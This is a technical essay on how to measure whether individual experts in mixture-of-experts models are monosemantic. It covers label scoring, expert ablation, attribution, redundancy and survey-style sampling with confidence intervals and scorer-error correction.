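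This requires a rule for deciding when a description contains a hidden "or". *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) is a useful starting point. PRISM generates several descriptions for each unit and gives the unit a higher polysemanticity score if their meanings are further apart. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, the descriptions cover quantities and periods of time, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

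When it is unclear whether two descriptions belong together, researchers can test whether a shared description predicts anything new. For example, the Qwen expert whose features are mostly about geography and weather might represent "the physical environment". If so, the router should also send it an unusually large share of tokens about soil and ocean currents. If the router doesn't, the broader phrase only restates "geography or weather", and the expert should be scored on whichever of those two descriptions fits it better.

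Random tokens from other experts are easy to reject, so they don't test whether a description is precise. Harder negatives would include the same words in other contexts and tokens for which the expert was nearly selected. In OLMoE, which selects eight experts, these could be tokens for which the expert ranked ninth to sixteenth. For the games expert, harder negatives would include cases where the router sent the word "and" in a games text to other experts. Scores on these harder negatives should stay separate from m(e), because a monosemantic expert may share its concept with others. If two experts each process half of all dates, many near misses for one will also be dates, but that doesn't make either expert polysemantic.

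Every score also needs null baselines. The one that takes the least compute is to score each expert with another expert's label from the same layer, which would expose the interchangeable labels in OLMoE's layer 1. Paulo and colleagues included random explanations in their tests for a similar purpose. Another baseline would replace the router's vectors with random ones, like the random directions in the BERT study, and repeat the procedure, including the labelling. If random groups of tokens score as well as the real ones, the labels are weak evidence of what the router learned. Scoring the experts in an untrained MoE model would show how much of the score depends on training.

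All of this would be cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection scoring with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $588 for 100,000 features with 100 texts each. At that rate, scoring one description for each of the 1,088 experts on 200 texts would cost about $13. Using 100 of the expert's own tokens instead of ten would shrink the margin of error on a share of 90 per cent from about 19 percentage points to 6.

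People should also check some of the scorer's answers. Paulo and colleagues compared detection scores with human ratings of 81 labels and found a rank correlation of 0.59. That is high enough to separate clearly good labels from clearly bad ones, but an expert near the threshold could easily be misclassified.

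## Deleting experts and tracing their effect on the output

Routing statistics and labels mostly describe when an expert is active. An expert might process most of the dates in a text and still not affect the model's predictions, because its output is close to zero or because a later layer cancels it. To find out what the expert does, researchers have to change only that expert and compare the model's predictions with and without the change. They usually delete the expert, which is also called ablation.

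"Deleting an expert" can mean several things. In the four-expert layer from the first section, the router gave expert 1 a weight of 0.75 and expert 3 a weight of 0.25. Expert 1's output was (4, 0) and expert 3's was (0, 16), so the layer's output was (3, 4). Suppose expert 2, which the router did not select, would have output (0, 14).

| How a researcher deletes expert 3 | Layer's output |
|---|---|
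| Zeroing: replace its output with zeros | (3, 0) |
| Rescaling: drop it and raise expert 1's weight to 1 | (4, 0) |
| Rerouting: let the router select expert 2 instead | (3.4, 2.0) |

Zeroing measures what expert 3 contributed. Rerouting measures how well the layer manages without it, so a good substitute can hide a large contribution.

### A deletion score for image classifiers

Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (*Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, 2024) zeroed experts in image classifiers. They added an MoE layer at or near the output of two pretrained vision models, CLIP and DINO, and trained the models further on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each expert is a single matrix, and the router can give weight to any number of experts.

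For each expert, they set its matrix to zero and recorded the model's accuracy on every class. If the accuracy on class c is y_c before the deletion and ŷ_c after it, the relative loss is

d_c = (y_c − ŷ_c) / y_c

This is 1 if the model loses all its accuracy on the class, 0 if nothing changes, and negative if the deletion helps. A perfectly class-specific expert would have a 1 for one class and a 0 for all the others. Oldfield and colleagues define class-level polysemanticity as the distance from that ideal:

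p = √( Σ (d_c − u_c)² )

Here u_c is 1 for the class with the largest loss and 0 for every other class, so a lower p means a more monosemantic expert.

Suppose there are only three classes, zebras, lorries and teapots, and the full model gets 80, 90 and 60 per cent of them right.

| Expert deleted | Accuracy afterwards | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8%, 90%, 60% | (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.10 |
| B | 40%, 45%, 60% | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.71 |
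| C | 76%, 90%, 60% | (0.05, 0, 0) | 0.95 |
| D | 0%, 0%, 60% | (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 |

For expert B, p = √((0.5 − 1)² + 0.5² + 0²) = 0.71. Expert C affects only zebras, yet its score is worse than B's and almost as bad as D's. The score combines how many classes an expert affects with how strongly it affects them, so an expert that weakly affects a single class looks polysemantic. One could instead report the size of the effect and the share of the total loss that falls on one class separately. That share is 100 per cent for A and C and 50 per cent for B and D.

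Oldfield and colleagues found that the average p fell steadily as they increased the number of experts from 32 to 1,024. The trend held for both vision models, whether the MoE layer was the last or the second-to-last.

### The experts that the average leaves out

The average covers only experts whose deletion changes the accuracy on at least one class. Oldfield and colleagues do not say how many experts that is. A chart in their appendix counts the training images on which each expert has a weight of at least 0.5. Some experts have no such images, but the images are spread fairly evenly over the rest. The chart doesn't show how many experts the average covers, because deleting an expert can leave the accuracy unchanged even if the expert has a large weight on many images.

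Leaving out experts that have no effect is reasonable for an average, because the formula would give each of them a p of exactly 1. If 300 of the 1,024 experts have an effect and their average is 0.6, including the others would raise it to 0.88. But prevalence also depends on whether the experts without an effect are counted. If 150 of the 300 are monosemantic by some threshold, the prevalence is 50 per cent of the experts with an effect but only 15 per cent of all experts. If the share of experts without an effect grows with the size of the layer, including them in the prevalence could weaken or even reverse the trend.

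The number of classes also limits what we can infer about language models from the trend. If each of the 1,000 classes depends on one expert, a layer with 32 experts averages about 31 classes per expert, while a layer with 1,024 has enough experts for one per class. Layers in standard MoE language models have far fewer experts than there are concepts to represent, so they resemble the 32-expert layer more than the 1,024-expert one.

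ImageNet classes also differ from concepts. An expert that recognised fur would affect dozens of animal classes and get a high p, even though fur is a single concept. Oldfield and colleagues call the classes an imperfect proxy for this reason, and measure p only for the vision models.

For language, they tried to activate experts more strongly instead of deleting them. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 2,048 experts per layer, then added the router's vector for a chosen expert to the layer's input at every token. When they did this with four hand-picked experts, the model continued "The biggest issue of today's world is" with text about the weather, police violence, programming or foreign politics, depending on the expert. They report that many other experts did not steer the text as recognisably. The method also changes the input to every other expert in the layer, so the new topic may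 come partly from the added vector and not from the chosen expert.

### Monet's deletions

Park and colleagues deleted experts in groups. For each of the 14 MMLU domains, they removed all the Monet experts that their twofold rule had assigned to it and then tested the model on every domain. They did something similar with three other models. In OLMoE, where no expert passed the rule, they removed the experts that were most often the most active in the domain. In the dense LLaMA model, they suppressed neurons. In Gemma 2, a dense Google model, they suppressed features of sparse autoencoders. These are the average changes in accuracy over the 14 deletions, in percentage points:

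| Model | Target domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| OLMoE | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| LLaMA | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 2 with autoencoders | −4.2 | −4.0 |

Monet's deletions were by far the most selective, damaging performance in the target domain about 15 times as much as in the other domains. The 14-by-14 design also provides controls. Deleting the biology experts lowered biology accuracy by 4.7 points, whereas the 13 other deletions changed it by between −2.4 and +1.4 points.

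The comparison with the other models is weaker than it looks in the table. Gemma 2 loses 3.9 points on average as soon as its activity passes through the autoencoders, before anyone suppresses a feature. Suppressing features takes off about 0.3 points more in the target domain and less than 0.1 elsewhere, so this baseline hardly tests whether the features are clean. In LLaMA, Park and colleagues removed about 6 per cent of the neurons per domain, compared with 2.2 per cent of the experts in Monet.

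The twofold rule also favours Monet, because deleting an expert that meets it is unlikely to do much harm in other domains. The OLMoE experts were not selected by this rule, and an expert that is often the most active in one domain may be highly active in all of them.

The effects are also modest. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Monet averages about 35 per cent before any deletion, so losing 2.7 points removes about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Its accuracy in mathematics fell from 25.3 to 22.2 per cent, but this can hardly be a loss of knowledge, because it was barely better than guessing before the deletion. The 4.1-point drop in engineering is six questions out of 145.

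The effects were much larger for programming. Park and colleagues measured the share of problems that CodeMonet solves at least once in 100 attempts. Deleting the Python experts lowered this share by 30.6 points for Python and by an average of 1.1 points for the five other languages. Deleting another language's experts lowered that language's share by between 9.1 and 26.6 points.

JavaScript had the smallest loss, although it has more than three times as many assigned experts as Python. The number of assigned experts is therefore a poor guide to how much an ability depends on them.

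It is also unclear what ability the model lost. After the Python deletion, CodeMonet wrote a C-style program when prompted for a Python function that returns the length of a string. On another problem, it wrote a shell script to start a web server. The deleted experts may have contained knowledge of how to solve the problems, or they may mostly have kept the model writing in Python.

### Deleting "toxic" experts

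Park and colleagues chose experts for a third set of deletions by the correlation between their routing weights and the toxicity of the text. They then had Monet complete 1,200 difficult prompts 25 times each. Expected maximum toxicity is the toxicity of the worst of the 25 completions, averaged over prompts. These are the results for toxic prompts:

| Experts deleted | Expected maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic completion | Average score on eight general benchmarks |
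|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.795 | 92.6% | 0.478 |
| 1.0% | 0.767 | 90.9% | 0.479 |
| 4.1% | 0.657 | 76.8% | 0.478 |
| 14.4% | 0.552 | 56.4% | 0.467 |

Deleting experts made the model less toxic with almost no loss on the benchmarks, at least up to 4.1 per cent of experts. But the table has no row for deleting the same number of random experts, so some of the drop in toxicity could come from a general change in style.

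The four "toxic" experts that Park and colleagues display cast doubt on whether the group's members have toxicity in common. One is active on "idiot" but also on "idolatrous", another on "damn", and another on the symbols that replace letters in censored swearwords. The last is active on "diseases", "infections" and "cancers", mostly in text about remedies and prevention. Its correlation with toxicity is 0.34, slightly higher than the 0.32 of the expert for censored swearwords. Deleting the group can reduce toxicity even if it contains experts like this one, whose activity has an innocent explanation.

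### Why a group result says little about its members

Monet's biology group contains about 40,000 entries across the six sets of routing weights. Deleting all of them costs 4.7 points, or about a ten-thousandth of a point per expert. At least three different situations would produce that result:

- Every expert in the group contributes a little to biology and does nothing else.
- A few hundred experts contribute everything, and the rest passed the twofold rule by chance.
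- Every expert contributes a little to biology and also does something unrelated that MMLU doesn't test, such as closing brackets.

The share of monosemantic experts in the group could be 100 per cent in the first situation and zero in the last. The deletion therefore supports the claim about the group but not the claim about individual experts.

Intervening on a group of experts can still be useful. In another experiment, Oldfield and colleagues corrected a classifier that often failed to recognise blond hair on men. They adjusted its output according to how closely an image's routing weights matched the average for blond men. Accuracy on blond men rose from 41 to 85 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 95.9 to 94.9 per cent. The correction uses a combination of experts, so it could work even if no single expert represented blond men.

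To test members, researchers would draw experts at random from the group and delete them one at a time. Exam accuracy is too coarse for this, because it changes only when an answer flips. A finer measure is the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token:

Δ = log p(before deletion) − log p(after deletion)

One could compute Δ on a random sample of the tokens that the expert processes, add up the positive values, and find the share that comes from tokens fitting one concept. If dates account for 80 per cent of the total, the expert scores 0.8. This would be an output-based counterpart to the label score m(e) proposed earlier, and it would need the same rule against descriptions that hide an "or". Negative values need to be reported separately, because "dates" does not fully describe an expert that improves predictions about dates but worsens predictions about eggs.

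### The trigger-and-target test

Herbst and colleagues tested individual experts chosen at random, which avoids the problems with groups and with showcase experts. They took ten experts from each of OLMoE's layers 4, 9 and 14. Gemini 3 Flash Preview used each expert's label to write 20 short test cases, or 600 in total, which the researchers checked by hand.

Each case has a trigger word, on which the expert should be active, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". Herbst and colleagues calculated how much each expert in the layer contributed to the target's logit, the score the model gives a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. They then ranked the experts by contribution.

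In most cases, the chosen expert was the largest contributor or among the eight largest. As a control, the same experts were checked on test cases written for other experts in the layer. In 80 per cent of these, the router did not select the expert.

Both results need a baseline. OLMoE uses eight experts per token, so at most eight in a layer can contribute. Any selected expert that raises the target's logit is therefore automatically in the top eight. Only the cases where an expert ranked first show that it contributed more than the other active experts.

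The control figure is also close to chance, because the router leaves an average OLMoE expert unselected 87.5 per cent of the time. An expert left unselected in 80 per cent of control cases is, if anything, selected slightly more often than average. The contrast with the matched cases, in which the router consistently selected the expert, does support the labels.

This shows that many labels correctly predict some of the inputs on which an expert is active, but not that a label covers everything the expert does, because all the matched cases come from the label. If an expert handles Python code, contracts and chess but its label mentions only Python, all 20 cases will be about Python and the expert can pass every one.

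The test can also miss a wrong label. It included expert 60 in layer 9, whose label mentions names from non-Western cultures, although Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert responds to letter patterns. Its test cases include "Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited the site" and "The bustling streets of Tokyo, Japan". If the names in these sentences also contain the letter patterns, the sentences can't distinguish between the two explanations. Better cases would include words that contain the patterns but aren't names, and non-Western names without the patterns.

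### Attribution is not ablation

Herbst and colleagues call their test "causal attribution" and conclude that it captures the model's causal mechanics. But they did not remove or alter any expert. They used direct logit attribution, which relies on the fact that every layer adds its output to a running total. The model's final scores are calculated from that total, so a researcher can split a token's logit approximately into contributions from each expert. (The split is approximate because the model also normalises the total, which the method replaces with a linear estimate.)

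This leaves out everything that later layers do in response to the expert. The difference can go either way:

| What happens in the model | Attribution to "room" | Fall in the logit after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The expert adds 2 to the logit, and a later layer reacts by subtracting 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The expert adds nothing directly, but a later layer uses its output to add 3 | 0 | 3 |

The problem is probably greatest in layer 4, because 11 more layers process its output before the model makes a prediction. An expert in layer 4 may mainly produce information that those later layers use.

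An expert's contribution to one logit can also be misleading by itself. If an expert adds 2 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary, its attribution to "room" is 2, but the probabilities don't change. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the expert's average contribution across the vocabulary.

Attribution takes less compute than ablation because one run of the model gives the contributions of all its experts, while ablation needs a new run for each deletion. This makes attribution a sensible way to find candidates. In their impact statement, Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative and checking them with further tests, including ablations.

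### Redundancy

Ablation has a blind spot of its own. Suppose two experts both handle dates, and either one is enough for the model to predict them well:

| Experts deleted | Accuracy on dates |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| First only | 90% |
| Second only | 90% |
| Both | 40% |

If two experts both handle dates and either can do so alone, a researcher who deletes experts one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither handles dates. This kind of overlap is plausible in real models because, as Lasy and colleagues pointed out, the usual penalty for uneven use of experts pushes the router to spread each subject over many of them. Later layers may also compensate for part of the deletion, and if the router reroutes tokens, another expert takes the deleted one's place.

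Some of the experts that Oldfield and colleagues left out of their average may be redundant in this way, while others may be unused. Routing weights can help tell them apart. An expert that never receives much weight is probably unused. One that receives a large weight on hundreds of images but has no effect when deleted may have a backup, or it may compute something that doesn't matter for the classification.

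Redundancy can make monosemantic experts look rarer than they are, because deleting an expert for dates has no measurable effect if another expert can fully replace it. Redundancy can also make a polysemantic expert look monosemantic. Suppose one expert handles dates and eggs, and a second expert also handles eggs. Deleting the first expert worsens only the predictions about dates, so that expert appears to have a single role.

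Deleting pairs of experts would reveal both mistakes. An OLMoE layer has 2,016 pairs, few enough to test them all, but a Monet layer has about 34 billion. In larger layers, researchers could test only pairs with similar labels or inputs. If deleting both experts does much more damage than the sum of the damage from deleting each alone, each expert was compensating for the loss of the other. This search would still miss backups in other layers and those that need three or more experts.

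## Estimating the share of monosemantic experts from a random sample

Scores for individual experts, whether from labels or deletions, give an estimate of the share that are monosemantic only if the scored experts are a fair sample of the population. Survey researchers face the same problem when they estimate how many adults smoke, and most of their methods work here too.

### The procedure

The steps below use Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers with 128 experts each. The label score proposed earlier, m(e), is the share of expert e's tokens that fit the best single-concept description minus the share of other experts' tokens that fit the same description.

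1. List all 6,144 experts, including any that seem inactive.
2. Write down the score, the threshold t, the text corpus and the number of experts to draw before scoring anything.
3. Run the model on the corpus and count the tokens that the router sends to each expert. Divide each layer into four usage bands of 32 experts, from the least used to the most used.
4. Draw two experts at random from each band. This gives 48 × 4 × 2 = 384 experts.
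5. Score all 384 and don't replace any that turn out to be confusing.
6. Have people rate some of the experts without seeing the scores, and use the ratings to correct for the scorer's mistakes.
7. Report the share that passes with a confidence interval, the usage-weighted share, the number of experts that were impossible to score, and the share at every other threshold.

Published interpretability studies have used random sampling and blind human ratings, and the correction in step 6 appears in recent work on language models as judges. The usage bands, intervals, sample sizes and allowances for clustering apply standard survey statistics to experts.

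Step 2 prevents researchers from trying several thresholds and reporting the most flattering one. Zhou and colleagues report the share of experts that are specialised, not monosemantic, but they state their rule, so even readers who disagree with it know what was counted. An expert is enriched for a domain if it holds a disproportionate share of that domain's neurons and the excess is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 307 of Qwen's 6,144 experts would pass a test at the 5 per cent level even if none had a preference. Depending on the model, an average of 13 to 23 per cent of experts were enriched for a given domain.

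### Drawing units at random

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is a good precedent from research on image recognition. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each of nine networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then judged which of two new images activated it more. Thirty people judged each unit, and the unit's score was the share of correct answers. Guessing would give 0.5, and the networks averaged about 0.8 when the example images were photographs.

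The researchers estimate that testing all roughly 7,000 units in one of the networks, GoogLeNet, would cost around $25,000. At that rate, a sample of 84 would cost about $300.

The questions initially used the most extreme images. When slightly less extreme ones were used for two of the networks, scores fell sharply, and the units that scored best on the easy questions did not always keep their high scores. Sampling units at random therefore doesn't correct for testing each unit only on inputs from the top of its range.

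Zimmermann and colleagues drew a layer first and then a unit from it, so units in small layers were more likely to be sampled than units in large ones. Suppose a network has one layer of 100 units, 80 per cent of them clean, and another of 900 units, 40 per cent clean. Equal samples from the two layers would contain about 60 per cent clean units, but the true share is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40 = 44 per cent. Weighting each layer's result by the layer's size removes the bias. This weighting makes no difference in Qwen because every layer has 128 experts.

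How researchers choose units matters more than how many they choose. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026), a paper on image networks, reports an average score of 0.83 for 430 neurons, on a scale from 0 to 1. But it includes only the 20 neurons in each layer whose top images were most alike, so this average can't be extended to the other neurons.

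*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) scores ten randomly drawn features of a sparse autoencoder for each setting. A language model looks at up to ten of a feature's activations and finds the largest subset that one concept explains, and the score depends on the size of that subset. This is a sensible score for a single unit, because a feature with two unrelated uses cannot get full marks from a label that lists both. But ten features are too few to estimate the share of monosemantic features with any precision.

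Drawing from layers and usage bands separately, as in steps 3 and 4, can make a sample more informative. Suppose 30 per cent of the experts in the early half of a model are clean and 90 per cent in the late half. A simple random sample might contain too many late experts and overestimate the prevalence. Drawing 50 experts from each half prevents this and makes the 100 experts as informative as a simple random sample of 160. If the layers and bands don't differ, the sample is about as informative as a simple random sample of the same size.

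### Intervals and sample sizes

If 60 of 100 randomly drawn experts pass the threshold, the best estimate of the prevalence is 60 per cent, but another draw would have given a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval allows for this and remains reliable when the share is close to 0 or 1. For an observed share p̂ in a sample of n experts, it goes from the lower to the upper value of

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

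where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence.

| Experts that pass | 95% interval for the prevalence |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 231 of 385 | 55% to 65% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 57% to 63% |

Before drawing a sample, researchers can calculate how many experts they need for a margin of error d:

n = z² p(1 − p) / d²

The required sample is largest when p = 0.5. For a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 experts. Halving the margin requires four times as many.

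When the population is large, its size has little effect on how many experts researchers need to sample. For a margin of 5 points, 385 random draws are enough for a Monet layer with 262,144 experts. Smaller populations need fewer draws because the sample covers a substantial part of the whole. The same margin requires about 360 of Qwen's 6,144 experts or 280 of OLMoE's 1,024. A single Qwen layer requires 97 of its 128 experts, so researchers may as well score them all.

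A sample in which no expert passes still puts an upper limit on the prevalence. If the true prevalence is p, the probability that 100 random experts all fail is (1 − p)^100, which drops below 5 per cent when p is above about 3 per cent. If all 100 fail, researchers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the prevalence is at most about 3 per cent. In a Monet layer, 3 per cent is still more than 7,700 experts.

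### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the scorer, which may pass polysemantic experts or fail monosemantic ones. A scorer's sensitivity is the share of truly monosemantic experts that it passes, and its specificity is the share of truly polysemantic experts that it fails.

Suppose a scorer with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60 judges 100 experts, of which 60 are monosemantic:

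| | Monosemantic | Polysemantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer passes | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Scorer fails | 6 | 24 | 30 |

The observed share is 70 per cent, 10 points too high. In general,

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

and solving for the true share gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it this way for language models that grade answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for choosing the human-labelled examples to shorten the interval.

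To estimate the scorer's sensitivity and specificity, researchers have people rate a random subset of the experts. The estimated sensitivity is the share of experts rated monosemantic that the scorer passes, and the estimated specificity is the share of those rated polysemantic that it fails. These simple shares are wrong if the researchers choose which experts to rate based on the scorer's verdict, for example by rating only those that passed.

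Researchers at Anthropic used this kind of human rating in 2023 to compare the neurons of a one-layer language model with the features of a sparse autoencoder. One team member rated a random set of 162 units without knowing which were neurons and which were features. The team divided each unit's activity range into 11 equal intervals and rated intervals separately against one overall hypothesis, so that a unit wasn't judged only by its top examples. The median score was 12 out of 14 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals. Rating experts in a mixture-of-experts model requires a similar design but with at least two raters, because in the BERT experiment described earlier, one annotator found almost three times as many patterns as another.

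The raters also shouldn't see the scorer's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language model judged whether recommended items were in a catalogue, and people labelled some of the same items to check its judgments. The labelling form showed them the model's verdict, which the paper lists as a source of bias towards that verdict. If raters judging whether experts are monosemantic are biased in the same way, the scorer will look more accurate than it is and the correction will be too small.

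The same paper shows that corrected shares can fall below zero when the error rates are estimated from too few labels. For film recommendations, only three labelled items were outside the catalogue, so the specificity was estimated from those three, and three of the four corrected shares were negative. The same could happen with experts if nearly all are monosemantic. At a prevalence of 95 per cent, 60 rated experts would include only about three polysemantic ones.

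A second danger is a scorer that barely separates the two kinds of expert. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, since the formula divides by it. The paper also considers PPI++, a method that starts from the human ratings and adjusts them with the scorer's results:

true = human share + λ × (scorer's share overall − scorer's share among the rated experts)

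The number λ is larger when the scorer's verdicts match people's more closely. If the scorer passes 74 per cent of the experts that people rated and 70 per cent of the others, the rated experts were probably monosemantic slightly more often than average, so PPI++ lowers the estimate slightly.

The table compares the two methods with an estimate from the human ratings alone. It assumes that the true prevalence is 60 per cent, that people rated 100 random experts, and that the scorer judged those 100 and another 400. The margins are approximate.

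| Method | Scorer with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.60 | Scorer with 0.95 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | ±10 points | ±10 points |
| Correction formula | ±18 points | ±7 points |
| PPI++ | ±8 points | ±6 points |

With the weaker scorer, the corrected estimate is less precise than the 100 human ratings alone. Scoring more experts would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the error rates. The margin would be about 15 points even with an unlimited number of scored experts.

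The one advantage of the correction formula over PPI++ is that researchers can in principle reuse the error rates for another model. They could have people rate experts in OLMoE and then apply the correction to Qwen without new ratings, but this works only if the scorer has the same error rates in both models. Suppose the specificity is 0.60 in OLMoE but 0.80 in Qwen. With an observed share of 0.70 in Qwen, the borrowed rate gives an estimate of 60 per cent when the right answer is 71 per cent. Error rates may also differ between layers of one model, so researchers should have people rate experts from early, middle and late layers.

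### Weighting by usage

Prevalence counts every expert once, so it can differ greatly from the share of the model's work that monosemantic experts do. Suppose a layer has eight experts. Six are clean, and each receives 5 per cent of the layer's routed tokens. The other two are polysemantic, and each receives 35 per cent. The prevalence is 75 per cent, but clean experts process only 30 per cent of the tokens. If u(e) is the number of tokens that expert e processes, the usage-weighted prevalence is

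p_u(t) = (sum of u(e) over experts with m(e) ≥ t) / (sum of u(e) over all experts)

Someone who wants to understand how a model handles typical text needs this figure, but the unweighted one may matter more to someone looking for rare faults, which could involve experts that the router seldom selects.

There is some evidence from sparse autoencoders that heavily used units are harder to interpret. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures each feature's share of the total activity on each input. In autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8 per cent of the activity. The features with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret, so an average that counts every feature equally overstates how interpretable the autoencoder is in use. It is uncertain whether the same is true of experts. Usage probably varies less among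 experts than among features, because training usually penalizes uneven use.

Researchers could weight each expert by the total size of its contributions, g_i‖E_i(x)‖, instead of by its number of tokens. This weight is closer to the measure in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*.

A simple random sample of experts can estimate both unweighted and usage-weighted prevalence, but the weighted estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on a few heavily used experts. If 100 sampled experts have the same mix of usage as the eight in the example, the weighted share is roughly as precise as an unweighted share from 48 experts. Researchers who mainly want the weighted figure would do better to pick a random token and then one of the experts that processed it. This selects heavily used experts more often, so the unweighted share in the sample estimates the usage-weighted prevalence.

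### Inactive experts

Some experts may process too few tokens to score. Dropping them changes the population that the estimate describes, and readers won't know this unless the exclusion is reported. The Anthropic team excluded 460 of the 4,096 features in its main autoencoder from its analysis, because 168 were never active in 100 million examples and the other 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. If 80 per cent of the remaining 3,636 were interpretable, the share of all 4,096 would be 71 per cent, or higher if any of the excluded features were interpretable too.

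An expert can also seem inactive because the corpus is too small or lacks the right kind of text. If the router selects an expert for one token in a million, that expert will process about two tokens in a corpus of two million, and collecting 200 would take a corpus of about 200 million. An expert that specializes in Finnish could seem inactive in an English corpus. Researchers should try a larger and more varied corpus before they give up on an expert.

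For experts that still cannot be scored, the safest course is to report a range. Suppose researchers draw 100 experts, of which 54 pass, 36 fail and 10 cannot be scored. The share among scored experts is 54 of 90, or 60 per cent. The share among all 100 is between 54 per cent, if none of the ten is monosemantic, and 64 per cent, if all of them are. This range is separate from the sampling interval, and a larger sample would not narrow it.

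### Every threshold, not one

Any single threshold for counting an expert as monosemantic is partly arbitrary, and the choice can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose every expert in model A scores 0.75, while half of the experts in model B score 0.95 and the other half score 0.30. At a threshold of 0.7, model A has the larger share of monosemantic experts (100% versus 50%), but at 0.8, model B does (50% versus 0%).

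| Threshold t | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 50% |

At a threshold of 0.7, A appears to have twice as many monosemantic experts as B, but at 0.8 it appears to have none. Plotting the prevalence p(t) against every threshold t from 0 to 1 shows how the two models actually differ. The threshold from step 2 still belongs on the plot, marked as the one the researchers chose in advance.

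Real scores can be just as sensitive. For four Qwen experts, Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 of the features that each expert mainly drives and had GPT-5.5 judge what share fitted the expert's theme. As a baseline, they did the same with features from the other 127 experts in the layer. The difference between the two shares is similar to m(e), but it counts features instead of tokens.

| Theme | Expert's own features | Other experts' features | Difference |
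|---|---|---|---|
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% | 0.85 |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% | 0.76 |
| Front-end development | 78.6% | 3.5% | 0.75 |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% | 0.52 |

All four experts pass at a threshold of 0.5, three pass at 0.7 and one passes at 0.8. These shares don't estimate prevalence, because Zhuo and colleagues chose the four experts as examples. The same layer contains expert 72, whose features cover two unrelated subjects, algorithms and physical fitness. The researchers had already generated descriptions of the sampled features for all 128 experts, so extending the test to the whole layer would require only a theme for each expert and more yes-or-no judgements.

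Noise in the scores also distorts the curve. Suppose researchers estimate each score in model A from 100 tokens and no token from another expert fits the description. An expert with a true score of 0.75 will reach 0.8 by chance about 15 per cent of the time, so the plot will show about 15 per cent of A's experts above a threshold that none of them meets. With 1,000 tokens per expert, this almost never happens. Researchers who correct for the scorer's mistakes also need a separate sensitivity and specificity at each threshold, because raising the threshold excludes more polysemantic experts but also more monosemantic ones.

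### Experts that share layers or parts

The intervals above assume that researchers draw each expert separately. If they draw experts in clusters, and experts in the same cluster tend to have similar scores, the sample is less informative than its size suggests. For clusters of k experts in which the results have a correlation of r, the design effect is

D = 1 + (k − 1) r

and n experts carry as much information as n / D separate draws.

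This matters for Monet, where each expert combines one of 512 first parts with one of 512 second parts. Suppose researchers pick ten first parts at random and test ten experts that contain each one. In one version of Monet, experts with the same first part have the same neurons, so their scores may well be similar. If the correlation between those scores is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the 100 experts give about as much precision as 27 independent draws. If 60 of them pass, the interval is about 41 to 76 per cent, compared with 50 to 69 per cent for 100 independent draws.

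A grid is worse for estimating the share. If the researchers test all 100 pairings of ten first parts with ten second parts, each expert shares its first part with nine others and its second part with nine more. With a correlation of 0.3 in both directions, the design effect is 1 + 2.7 + 2.7 = 6.4, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 16 independent draws. A grid is still useful for finding out whether first parts or second parts do more to make an expert monosemantic.

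To estimate the share of monosemantic experts in a layer, researchers can draw 100 different first parts and 100 different second parts and pair them at random. Every expert in the layer has the same chance of selection, and no two sampled experts share a part. A simple random sample from all 262,144 experts would also give a valid estimate for that layer, with only a few experts sharing a part by chance.

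Even then, a few parts may account for many of the clean experts, as they could for Monet's biology specialists. A report on Monet should therefore include the number of different parts in the clean experts.

Layers are also clusters. Zhuo and colleagues analysed all 384 experts in three Qwen layers, and Herbst and colleagues also labelled three layers of the same model. If the three layers were chosen at random and the correlation within a layer were only 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 127 × 0.05 = 7.35. An estimate for the whole model from those 384 experts would then be about as precise as one from 52 independent draws. The procedure at the start of this section avoids this problem by taking eight experts from each of the 48 layers, which also gives 384. It needs little extra computation, since a single run of the model produces the activity of every layer.

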